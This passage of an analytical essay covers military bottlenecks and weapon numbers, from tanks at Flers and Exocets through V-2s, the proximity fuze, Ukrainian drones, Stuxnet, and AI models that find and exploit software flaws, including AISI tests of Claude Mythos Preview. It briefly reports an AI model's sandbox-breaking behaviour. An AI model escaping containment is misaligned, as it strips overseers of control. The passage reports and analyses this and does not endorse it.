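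In Haig's defence, History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* notes that the tanks' poor performance may have lulled the German command into thinking them ineffective. Events in 1917 support this. In April the Germans captured a tank at Bullecourt and found that armour-piercing bullets went straight through it. According to The Tank Museum's *German Responses to the Tank*, they did not know that this tank had no armour plate. They disbanded several anti-tank batteries and cut back work on their own tank.

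On 20 November 1917 the British attacked at Cambrai with 476 tanks, 378 of them fighting tanks. The ground was firm, and there was no long bombardment of the kind that usually warned the defenders. In places the British advanced about five miles in a day, more than three times as far as at Flers. But 179 tanks were out of action by the evening, and a German counter-attack ten days later recovered much of the ground. The battle did not change the date or the terms of the peace.

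The critics were therefore wrong that Flers had used up the surprise for good, but Haig could not have known that the Germans would capture a tank that would mislead them. More tanks at Flers would probably not have changed much. Fasse quotes the historian Trevor Pidgeon, who thought that 25 tanks that reached France just too late might have made a difference, but if they had broken down and got stuck as often as the others, only about nine would have gone into action. The engines were too weak for ground full of shell holes, and the crews had not trained with the infantry. Waiting would have made each tank more effective and provided more of them.

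A larger number did not help the French in April 1917, when the Germans were expecting tanks. The French lost 76 of their 132 tanks, which 1914-1918-online's *Tanks and Tank Warfare* attributes to poor planning and difficult terrain.

### Five Exocet missiles

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, its navy had five French Super Étendard jets and five air-launched Exocet anti-ship missiles, according to The National Interest's *Argentina Wielded These French Planes in the Falkland War*. France then stopped deliveries. Britain sent a fleet that depended on just two aircraft carriers, HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible, for nearly all its fighter cover. British commanders doubted that they could retake the islands if they lost a carrier.

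Operation Corporate's *Super Etendard* lists how Argentina used the five missiles. Two jets fired one each on 4 May, and one missile hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, killing 20 sailors. The ship sank six days later. Two more, fired on 25 May, led to the loss of the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor. Argentina fired the last at the ships around Invincible on 30 May, and a British warship apparently shot it down.

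British ships already carried their main countermeasure, decoys that threw up clouds of metal strips to confuse a missile's radar, but Sheffield's crew did not detect the attack in time to use them. Three weeks later, Argentine pilots were trying to hit the two British carriers, according to a website on the loss of the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor*. The National Interest's *Excocet* describes how a frigate's countermeasures drew the missiles away and they hit *Atlantic Conveyor* instead. After the first attack, the British also kept their carriers farther from the islands, which left their fighters less time over the combat area.

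The fleet lost most of its heavy transport helicopters with the supply ship, so British troops had to cross much of East Falkland on foot. The missiles caused serious losses and some delay, but they did not prevent a British victory. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June.

A few more might have done so. If each missile had a one in ten chance of disabling a carrier, five would have given Argentina a 41% chance of disabling at least one. Argentina had ordered 14 of the jets, and 14 missiles would have raised the chance to 77%. Firing them together might also have overwhelmed the ships' defences. But the jets needed refuelling in the air to reach the fleet, and Argentina had only two tankers. If Argentina had delayed the invasion until the rest of the order arrived, the bottleneck would still have been two carriers, and it would have had a much better chance of hitting one.

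### HIMARS and the Russian depots

Ukraine received its first four HIMARS, American truck-mounted rocket launchers, in June 2022 and had about a dozen by late July. Each carries six guided rockets with a range of about 50 miles. Russia fired far more shells than Ukraine that summer and stored much of its ammunition in large depots near railway stations, which most Ukrainian guns could not reach. On 25 July Ukraine's defence minister said the launchers had destroyed 50 of these depots. Nobody has confirmed the exact count, but videos showed many large explosions, and Russian shelling in the east seems to have fallen for a time.

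Russia needed no new technology to respond. Over the following weeks and months, its army split its depots into smaller ones and moved many of them out of range. Later it jammed the satellite signals that guided the rockets. Dispersing the depots did lasting harm to Russian supply, because trucks had to carry shells much farther from the railway. If the drive to the guns grew from 20 miles to 60, the army needed about three times as many trucks to deliver the same number of shells each day.

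Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro River, around the city of Kherson, depended on a few bridges, which could not be dispersed. Ukrainian rockets made the main road bridge unusable for heavy traffic in July. Russia switched to ferries and pontoons, and Ukraine attacked those too. In November Russia withdrew from the west bank, and its commander gave the difficulty of supplying Kherson as a reason. A Ukrainian ground offensive had also been pressing these troops since August, so the rocket launchers were only part of the reason Ukraine regained the city, and they did not decide the war.

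Hitting 50 depots with six rockets each would take 300 rockets. Four launchers would have to fire and reload about a dozen times each, while 50 launchers could fire them all in one volley, before Russia moved any ammunition. Ukraine would have needed to know where every depot was at the same moment, and to have an army ready to attack while Russia's guns were short of shells. In July 2022 its main offensives were still more than a month away.

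After both sides adapted, the war depended more on steady supply, including millions of drones. Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues conclude from the fighting in *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable* that long wars require weapons that are cheap, replaceable and quick to field.

### Ukraine's Spiderweb attack

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones in an operation it called Spiderweb. Agents had hidden the drones in the roofs of wooden cabins and sent them deep into Russia on trucks. The attack took a year and a half to prepare. Its main targets were long-range bombers that Russia used to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Most were models that Russia no longer builds, which made them a bottleneck, and they were parked in the open.

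Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about ten. A Russian deputy foreign minister said the aircraft were damaged and that Russia would repair them, but satellite images and videos showed that some were burnt out. The attack used about three drones for each aircraft hit if the Ukrainian count is right, or about 12 for each aircraft destroyed if the American estimate is.

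Russia reacted within days by searching trucks and moving bombers to more distant bases. Within a week it launched more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine in a single night. Russia cannot replace the bombers it lost, but the attack did not end the bombardment or the war.

Ukraine said that the 41 aircraft made up 34% of Russia's cruise-missile bombers, which implies a fleet of about 120. At 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed, destroying the whole fleet would have taken about 1,400 drones, or 12 times as many as Ukraine used. That many drones would have been cheap to build but hard to hide. If the attack used one truck for each of its five target bases, and each truck had a 5% risk of discovery, all five would arrive unnoticed 77% of the time. With 12 times as many trucks, all 60 would arrive unnoticed only about 5% of the time. Even if the larger attack had destroyed every bomber,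 Russia could still have launched missiles from ships and from the ground.

### Striking early or waiting

An attacker with a few units of a new weapon can use them at once or build more first. Waiting adds to the stock, but the opponent may discover the weapon in the meantime and prepare for it.

Suppose an attacker has 20 units, builds two more a day, and faces a 1% risk each day that the opponent discovers the weapon and makes it useless. Each day of waiting adds two units but carries an expected loss of 1% of the stock. If every unit adds the same effect, the attacker does better to wait until that loss equals two units, which happens at 200 units, after 90 days. The chance of keeping the secret that long is about 40%, so the expected effect is that of about 80 units, four times the effect of striking on the first day. If the daily risk were 10%, the attacker would do better to strike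 at once with the 20.

The choice is harder if any attack below a certain size would fail.

| Units needed for success | Days of waiting | Chance that the secret holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 40 | 67% |
| 200 | 90 | 40% |
| 400 | 190 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 490 | under 1% |

A bottleneck presents fewer targets, so the attacker needs fewer weapons and there is less time for a leak. When a method of attack will work only once, as with drones hidden in trucks, the attacker also has good reason to use the whole stock in a single day.

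Waiting to use a weapon makes little sense if the opponent already knows about it and has no good answer to it. Dönitz wrote in September 1942 that he was gravely concerned about aircraft reaching the whole North Atlantic, and a year later his new weapons still could not protect the U-boats. Britain had no surprise to preserve, so every month without the Liberators only meant that it lost more ships.

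The opponent may also build the same weapon, but this can take much longer than finding a way to resist it. According to 1914-1918-online, Germany set up a tank department in September 1916, the month of the battle at Flers, but did not send a German-built tank into battle until early 1918.

Attackers also learn what is wrong with a weapon by using it early. J. F. C. Fuller, a British tank officer whom Fasse quotes, argued that no peacetime trial could replace a first battle. At Flers the British learned how badly their tanks coped with cratered ground while only a few dozen were at risk. If they had saved the tanks for one great attack, they might have learned this with hundreds at risk.

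## Weapons that mattered only in large numbers

An army may need thousands of a weapon because each unit does little damage or can be used only once, because the units must cover a wide area, or because countermeasures stop most of them. When several of these reasons apply, their effects on the number needed multiply.

Suppose ten tanks will attack at one of five river crossings, and the defender does not know which. If every drone destroys a tank, the defender needs ten at each crossing, or 50 in all. If it takes two hits to stop a tank, the defender needs 100, and if jamming also stops four drones in five, the defender needs 500. Each attack then uses up the 100 drones at that crossing, which the defender must replace before the next attack.

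In the formula N = M / (q × r), weak warheads and wide fronts raise M, while countermeasures lower q.

### The V-2 rocket

The German V-2 was the first practical ballistic missile. Its engine burned for about a minute, and the rocket then coasted to a target up to about 200 miles away, arriving faster than sound. Allied countermeasures contributed little to its failure. The historian Michael Neufeld explains in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* that the Allies could not shoot the V-2 down or find its mobile launch crews, and that its underground factory was hard to bomb.

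Germany built nearly 6,000 V-2 rockets, according to *V-2 with Meillerwagen* from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. Between September 1944 and March 1945, 1,115 hit England and 1,524 fell on continental Europe. About 15% malfunctioned and never left the ground, and many others broke up or exploded in the air. The rockets killed 2,754 people in England, or about 2.5 for each one that hit. The worst strike killed 561 people in an Antwerp cinema. Neufeld puts the total death toll at about 5,000 Allied civilians and soldiers.

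More people died producing the V-2 than were killed in V-2 attacks. Concentration camp prisoners assembled the rockets in tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, and Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of their deaths to the programme.

Each V-2 carried about 2,200 pounds of explosive according to the Air Force museum, or 1,650 according to a U.S. Department of Defense history. The 2,639 rockets that landed therefore carried between 1,900 and 2,600 British tons (of 2,240 pounds) in total. On 12 March 1945, 1,108 British bombers dropped about 4,850 tons of bombs on Dortmund. Even if only half that weight was explosive, that one raid delivered about as much explosive as all the V-2s that landed in seven months.

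An average of 13 V-2s arrived each day. Three of the bombers over Dortmund could have carried the same weight, and most bombers came back to fly again. Each rocket cost 50,000 to 100,000 marks, or $20,000 to $40,000 at the prewar exchange rate. That excludes development, the factory, and the 10,000 people and 3,000 vehicles that the museum says were devoted to V-2 operations. Neufeld thinks Germany would have done better to spend the money on ordinary aircraft.

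The museum suggests that Germany's forced-labour system could not produce enough V-2s to affect the outcome. Germany would have needed a very large number. German bombers had killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941 without bringing a surrender. At 2.5 deaths per hit, V-2s would have had to hit England about 17,000 times to kill as many. Fewer than half the rockets built landed anywhere, so Germany would have had to build nearly 40,000.

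A nuclear warhead would have changed this calculation. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, six to eight times the explosive in all the V-2s that landed. But it weighed more than four tons, and a V-2 could carry only about one. Neufeld says the ballistic missile became a global threat only with nuclear warheads, bigger engines and much better guidance.

Guidance would have mattered less against a large city than against a small target. The museum reports that German V-weapons missed by more than nine miles on average. American planners in 1945 assumed that an atomic bomb would destroy about four square miles, a circle just over a mile in radius. If the misses scattered evenly in all directions, with most of them near the average, only about one atomic-armed rocket in 80 would have landed close enough to destroy a chosen harbour or airfield. Germany would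 have needed more than 50 for an even chance of destroying it. A rocket aimed at central London could miss by nine miles and still hit the city.

### The proximity fuze

Before the Second World War, gunners firing at aircraft set a timer on each shell before loading it. If they misjudged the range slightly, the shell burst too early or too late. The proximity fuze, a British idea that American engineers developed and mass-produced, set off the shell when it detected an aircraft nearby.

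1. When the gun fired, the shock broke a small glass capsule of acid in the fuze, which activated a battery.
2. A tiny radio transmitter in the nose sent out a continuous wave, with the shell's body as part of its antenna.
3. An aircraft reflected some of the wave. Because the shell and the aircraft were closing on each other, the reflection came back at a slightly higher frequency.
4. The two waves combined to make a low-frequency ripple in the circuit, which grew stronger as the aircraft came nearer. When the ripple was strong enough, an electronic switch set off the shell.

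American factories made about 22 million proximity fuzes for about a billion dollars, half the cost of the atomic bomb project. The price per fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

The US Navy's five-inch guns fired both time-fuzed and proximity-fuzed shells, so the two can be compared fairly directly. By the navy's wartime count, the guns fired about 650 time-fuzed shells for each aircraft they shot down, compared with about 340 proximity-fuzed shells. In 1943, a quarter of the shells had proximity fuzes, and the navy credited them with half the aircraft shot down. That would make a proximity-fuzed shell about three times as effective as a time-fuzed one.

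Guns in Britain firing at V-1 flying bombs improved much more in the summer of 1944, from about 2,500 shells per bomb destroyed to about 100. But the gunners also received new radar and aiming computers that summer and moved to the coast, so the fuze accounts for only part of the improvement.

Even at one aircraft per 340 shells, a thousand proximity fuzes would have brought down only about three aircraft. Each fuze worked once, and nobody knew which ship the enemy would attack next, so every ship needed a full magazine. The Me 262 was also a great advance in quality, but only dozens reached the front, compared with millions of fuzes.

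To keep the enemy from copying the proximity fuze, the Allies spent most of the war allowing its use only where an unexploded shell was unlikely to be recovered, mainly over the sea. In December 1944, American artillery began using it against German ground troops, making shells burst above their heads. By then the factories had made enough fuzes for both uses, and Germany had little time left to respond.

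### Drones along a 750-mile front

Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Forecasts for 2026 vary. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn expected 5 to 6 million in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. The Defence Ministry planned more than 7 million (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*), and in July Zelensky gave a figure of 10 million a year. Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to the Ukrainian General Staff (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*).

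These numbers look smaller when spread along the front, which is about 750 miles long. Ukrainian drone units flew more than 11,000 missions a day in March 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Plans to Expand Drone Forces to 165,500 by Year End*. That is about 15 missions per mile each day, or fewer than one an hour. An FPV drone usually has only enough battery for a short flight, so a crew twenty miles from an attack can do little to help.

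Most of these drones can also be used only once. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

Jammers stop many drones before they reach a target by transmitting radio noise on the frequency that the drone and pilot use to communicate. Molloy writes that most FPV drones in 2023 used one of two frequency bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 their frequencies ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, so the defender needed many more jammers. Both armies also fly drones that exchange signals with the pilot through a hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind them. Jammers cannot block these signals, but nets, shotguns and interceptor drones can still stop the aircraft.

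Nobody has published a reliable count of how many drones are defeated by jamming alone. According to *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), Ukrainian sources usually put the overall success rate of FPV drones at 20% to 50%. The paper also reports figures from Ukrainian special forces showing that stopping an armoured vehicle with heavy added protection took 10 to 15 FPV drones on average.

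The same article models a campaign to knock out 450 armoured vehicles. It compares cheap FPV drones with loitering munitions, purpose-built military drones that can circle while waiting for a target. The success rates are the author's estimates, so the totals are illustrative.

| | FPV drone | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one | €1,000 | €35,000 |
| Needed against an enemy without countermeasures | 900 | about 560 |
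| Needed against a strong enemy, average success | about 2,370 | about 960 |
| Needed against a strong enemy, poor success | about 3,210 | about 1,020 |
| Cost in the last case | €3.2 million | €35.8 million |

Countermeasures raise the number of FPV drones needed by a factor of 2.6, but the number of loitering munitions by only 1.7. Even in the worst case, the FPV drones are still 11 times cheaper. But somebody has to carry three times as many of them to the front as loitering munitions, and each normally needs a skilled pilot throughout its flight. A force with good roads behind it can accept that, as Ukraine does, but marines on a remote island might not be able to.

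### What a hit costs

An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. Ukraine's forces received three to four drones for each confirmed hit in 2025, or roughly $900 to $1,600 worth at that price. Stopping a heavily protected vehicle with 10 to 15 of them would cost $3,000 to $6,000. Crews, reconnaissance drones and the many larger models add to these costs.

Better guidance can raise a drone's price but lower the cost of each drone that reaches its target. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Adding it to a $350 drone that arrives 15% of the time would cut the cost per arrival from about $2,300 to about $870 if the arrival rate rose to 75%. The army would also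 need only a fifth as many drones for the same number of arrivals. Steckler cautions that the strikes remain imprecise, so five times as many arrivals does not mean five times as many kills.

Long-range attacks cost far more. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) estimates that Ukraine must launch 100 to 150 drones, at up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through Russian air defences. That is as much as $1.2 million for each drone that gets through, and Russia can often repair a burnt refinery fairly easily. The attacks may still be worth making, as Plichta found in the *RUSI Journal* that they imposed severe costs on Russia even though it could shoot many of the drones down.

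By most accounts, drones now cause the majority of casualties. Horowitz and colleagues say 75% to 85% near the front, and Molloy says about 80%. In July 2026 Euromaidan Press attributed up to 90% of Russian casualties to FPV drones alone, but Ukraine's security council had put the FPV share of Russian losses at 60% in January. These figures do not all measure the same thing, and nobody can independently check most of them.

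Even so, a single mission achieves little. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported that drones struck 33,019 Russian personnel in more than 339,000 flights in December 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Syrsky*. That is about one person for every ten flights, although many of the flights were for reconnaissance or aimed at vehicles and buildings.

### Precise mass and the speed of copying

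Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls this way of fighting "precise mass". Armies used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. The V-2 was inaccurate and expensive, while a modern cruise missile is accurate but usually costs over a million dollars. In War on the Rocks, Horowitz and Schwartz argue that technology has made it less necessary to choose between scale and sophistication. With cheap chips, cameras and satellite navigation, even the Houthi movement in Yemen can attack ships with drones and impose billions of dollars in costs.

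Accuracy alone should reduce the number of weapons an army needs. But if accurate weapons are cheap, the enemy buys them too, and each side works to lower the other's success rate. In Ukraine, both sides have become more accurate and have used more drones every year.

*Evolution Not Revolution*, a February 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined drones in the first year and a half of the war in Ukraine. It found that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because each side quickly copied the other's successes. Many of the parts were commercial products that anyone could buy. Ukraine pioneered the use of racing drones as weapons, for instance, and Russia was soon using them against the Ukrainian offensive of summer 2023.

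The copying has continued. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted fibre-optic drones, which gave Russia an early advantage, Steckler writes. In 2025 Russian drones made supply roads near Pokrovsk so dangerous that some Ukrainian troops had to carry supplies in on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*. Russia also copied Ukraine's separate drone service. Balachuk (2026) reports in *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel* that the Russian service had grown to 101,000 people by April, with a target of 165,500 by the end of the year.

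The strongest challenge to the think tank's finding comes from 2026. Horowitz and colleagues credit Ukraine with fielding new drones faster than Russia could counter them, and report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February. That was less than 0.2% of the roughly 45,000 square miles of Ukraine that Russia held.

Ukraine's gains also had causes other than drones. On 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite internet service, which immediately weakened Russia's long-range drone attacks, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Russia was soon looking for substitutes. Horowitz and colleagues themselves doubt that Ukraine's gains have made a settlement more likely.

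Drones could still decide the war by attrition. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in April 2026 that for four months in a row, drones had killed or wounded more Russian soldiers than Russia had recruited. If that continued, the Russian army would eventually shrink. But according to Kyiv Post, he had said earlier in the year that the number of Russian troops in Ukraine had held steady at about 711,000 for six months. Some of the wounded also return to duty.

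Later evidence therefore supports the study's finding that copying prevented a decisive edge. But its judgement that small drones could not match artillery and mattered more for finding targets than for striking them is out of date. By early 2026, Syrskyi attributed 60% of fire damage at the front to drones and 40% to artillery.

### A working design is not a fielded force

In 2023 the United States started the Replicator programme to give its forces several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler writes that it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had already performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine.

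Replicator faced obstacles even though the Switchblade drone already existed when the programme began. It had no budget line of its own and depended on the existing contracts of the army, navy and other services. A committee of the services chose the drones, and two separate offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. American factories also lacked capacity, and units received the drones without new guidance on how to fight with them.

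Steckler, a former army aviation officer, groups such obstacles into eight kinds: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and the need for human approval. Solving one may expose another. A drone maker told him that building drones in the United States can cost 100 times as much as in Ukraine, because American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons. Ukraine still buys many of those parts and pays its factory workers about a tenth as much.

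Training people also takes time. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and its soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The US Army's new course lasts three weeks and runs six times a year.

Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In the RAND paper *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, they think large quantities of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. But they, too, say the Pentagon would have to change its doctrine, organisation, training and culture together, rather than just buy the drones.

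The Pentagon has since started a larger purchasing effort called Drone Dominance. It had ordered 22,320 drones by mid-2026 and received fewer than 3,000, according to Horowitz and colleagues. At Ukraine's average rate of use in 2025, the entire order would last three to four days.

Some projects have moved much faster. SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a drone reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. Less than a year later, American forces were using it in combat against Iran. Nobody outside the company seems to know how many it could build.

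Steckler expects that a total war with a country such as China would create the political will and money to remove most of the barriers. But these would not immediately replace the motors, batteries and basic chips that now come from China, and the war might be over before new factories could make them.

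## Software weapons that can be copied without a factory

A program that damages computers, or the machines they control, has no motors or batteries to manufacture. A team of specialists may take years to write it, but each additional copy costs almost nothing. Suppose 20 people work on such a program for two years, at $200,000 per person per year. The total is $8 million, or $800 per target if the program attacks 10,000 targets. Infectious agents also multiply without a factory. Machines that build machines might do so one day, but each new machine would still need materials and energy.

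The number of copies has little effect on what a program can achieve. If each drone in a batch has an even chance of hitting, about 50 out of 100 will hit. But all the copies of a program rely on the same flaw in the target's software. If there is an even chance that the opponent has already repaired it, 100 copies sent against identical computers will either all work or all fail, and a thousand more will not improve the odds. A second program that uses a different flaw would raise the chance that at least one works to 75%, and four different programs would raise it to 94%. The formula N = M / (q × r) applies when successes and failures average out, as they do for aircraft attacking bridges but not for copies of one program.

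### Flaws, access and time before repair

An attacker needs a flaw in the target's software, a way to exploit it, and access to a computer that runs the software. All three must still be there on the day of the attack, but before then the software's makers may find the flaw and issue a patch (a correction to the program), or the owner may replace the equipment for unrelated reasons.

Skilled people have been scarce too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, which found that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average and that the researchers who do this work stay up to date for only about three years.

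Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through the Firefox web browser's layers of protection. Repairing any one of them breaks the chain. If each flaw has a 10% chance of repair every month, a single flaw has a 53% chance of lasting six months, but a chain of three has only a 15% chance. Using an attack program also tends to reveal the flaws, because defenders can study a captured copy.

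### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. It used four software flaws that the vendors did not know about, and its developers must have studied the plant's equipment in detail. Stuxnet apparently destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Copies reached about 100,000 computers around the world but did little harm, because the program attacked only machinery set up like that at Natanz.

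Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, its stock of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010, and by 2015 it had installed nearly 20,000 centrifuges. The programme might have moved faster without Stuxnet, and a delay could have given sanctions and negotiations time to work. But the attack did not stop the programme, and Iran could prepare for another attack of the same kind.

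The NotPetya malware struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and spread to companies around the world within hours, making their computers unusable. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Microsoft had issued a patch for one of the flaws it exploited three months earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it.

The attack did not decide Russia's war in Ukraine, where the government kept working and the front hardly moved. Because copying was so easy, the damage spread far beyond Ukraine. Much of the cost fell on firms with no part in the war, such as the Danish shipping company Maersk, and the program also hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company.

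### What AI models could find by late 2026

AI models have begun to ease the shortage of experts. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

*Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model rated 6,202 of them as serious. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

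Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated the task would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It got through 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

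An attacker who could try ten times at that success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert a defender, who could block the other nine. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

The first version of Mythos Preview also failed on a second test network that included industrial equipment, getting stuck in the ordinary office part. A newer version succeeded there in three of ten attempts, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier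 projections*. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months.

Epoch AI found clearer progress in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. On a combined index of about 15 tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Progress in finding flaws is harder to judge. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to fund the search. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had already searched curl's code, so the result may reflect how few flaws were left more than the model's limits.

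Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. OpenAI limited the preview of its security model GPT-5.5 Cyber to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

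By November, Anthropic was selling its latest model in two forms (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks requests to write working attacks, and organisations have to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that others had published.

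Such restrictions may not preserve a lead for long. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI later concluded that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5, and that some early comparisons had used a weaker version. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* finds that, by most assessments, China will have similar models within a year, if it does not already. Because the models are software, a thief with enough computers could also run a stolen copy without having to build a model.

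### Patches can be copied too

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, and a patch is as easy to copy as an attack. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them for a single release. Two of the flaws Mozilla described were 15 and 20 years old. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

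Mozilla's effort still took code from more than 100 people, but many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 such projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to figures quoted on an Openwall mailing list (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the low number of patches weird and objects that Anthropic has not released details that outsiders could check, though some of the reports were probably only weeks old. While the volunteers worked through the list, an attacker with a similar model could search for the same flaws and then attack any computer whose owner had not installed the patch.

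The January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues suggests that AI may eventually favour defence. As ScienceBlog describes the argument, attackers now have the advantage because they need only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders must protect all of it. AI could help programmers write code with far fewer flaws. This would be especially useful where an attacker has to get through several layers. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three layers, the chance of getting through all three is 12.5%. Halving the chance for each layer would reduce that to about 1.6%.

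RAND also warns that an attacker who took over the AI system guarding a network could control the whole network. But AI monitoring already seems to help. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes a recent breach that the AI company Hugging Face detected almost instantly with the help of AI agents.

Another RAND author, Michael Sulmeyer, is more worried about attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), he argues that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers could not predict the results, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts. He expects AI to make cyberattacks much more useful strategically, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

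Each RAND paper could be right about a different period. Industrial equipment often runs for decades, and better code protects a power station only after its owner installs it. Until then, attackers could use AI against the old software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise thinks that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, but that this is far from guaranteed.

A side with a much better model might also keep finding flaws that nobody else could. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said each round of work with Claude left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. A security firm that Anthropic did not name reported that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Rivals using those models could therefore have found the other five-sixths. With a superintelligence,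 the share that only its owner could find might be far higher, and the owner could stockpile attacks with less fear that someone would fix the flaws first.

### Whether one cyberattack could decide a war

All copies of a program can act in the same minute, before the opponent has any warning. A single attack might therefore shut down a country's electricity, communications and transport at the same time.

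On 24 February 2022, about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. Russia had a large army ready to exploit the confusion, but the Ukrainians used other links, received Starlink terminals within days, and held Kyiv. By that summer, Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke were asking, in an article cited by CNAS, why cyberattacks had not played a larger part in the invasion.

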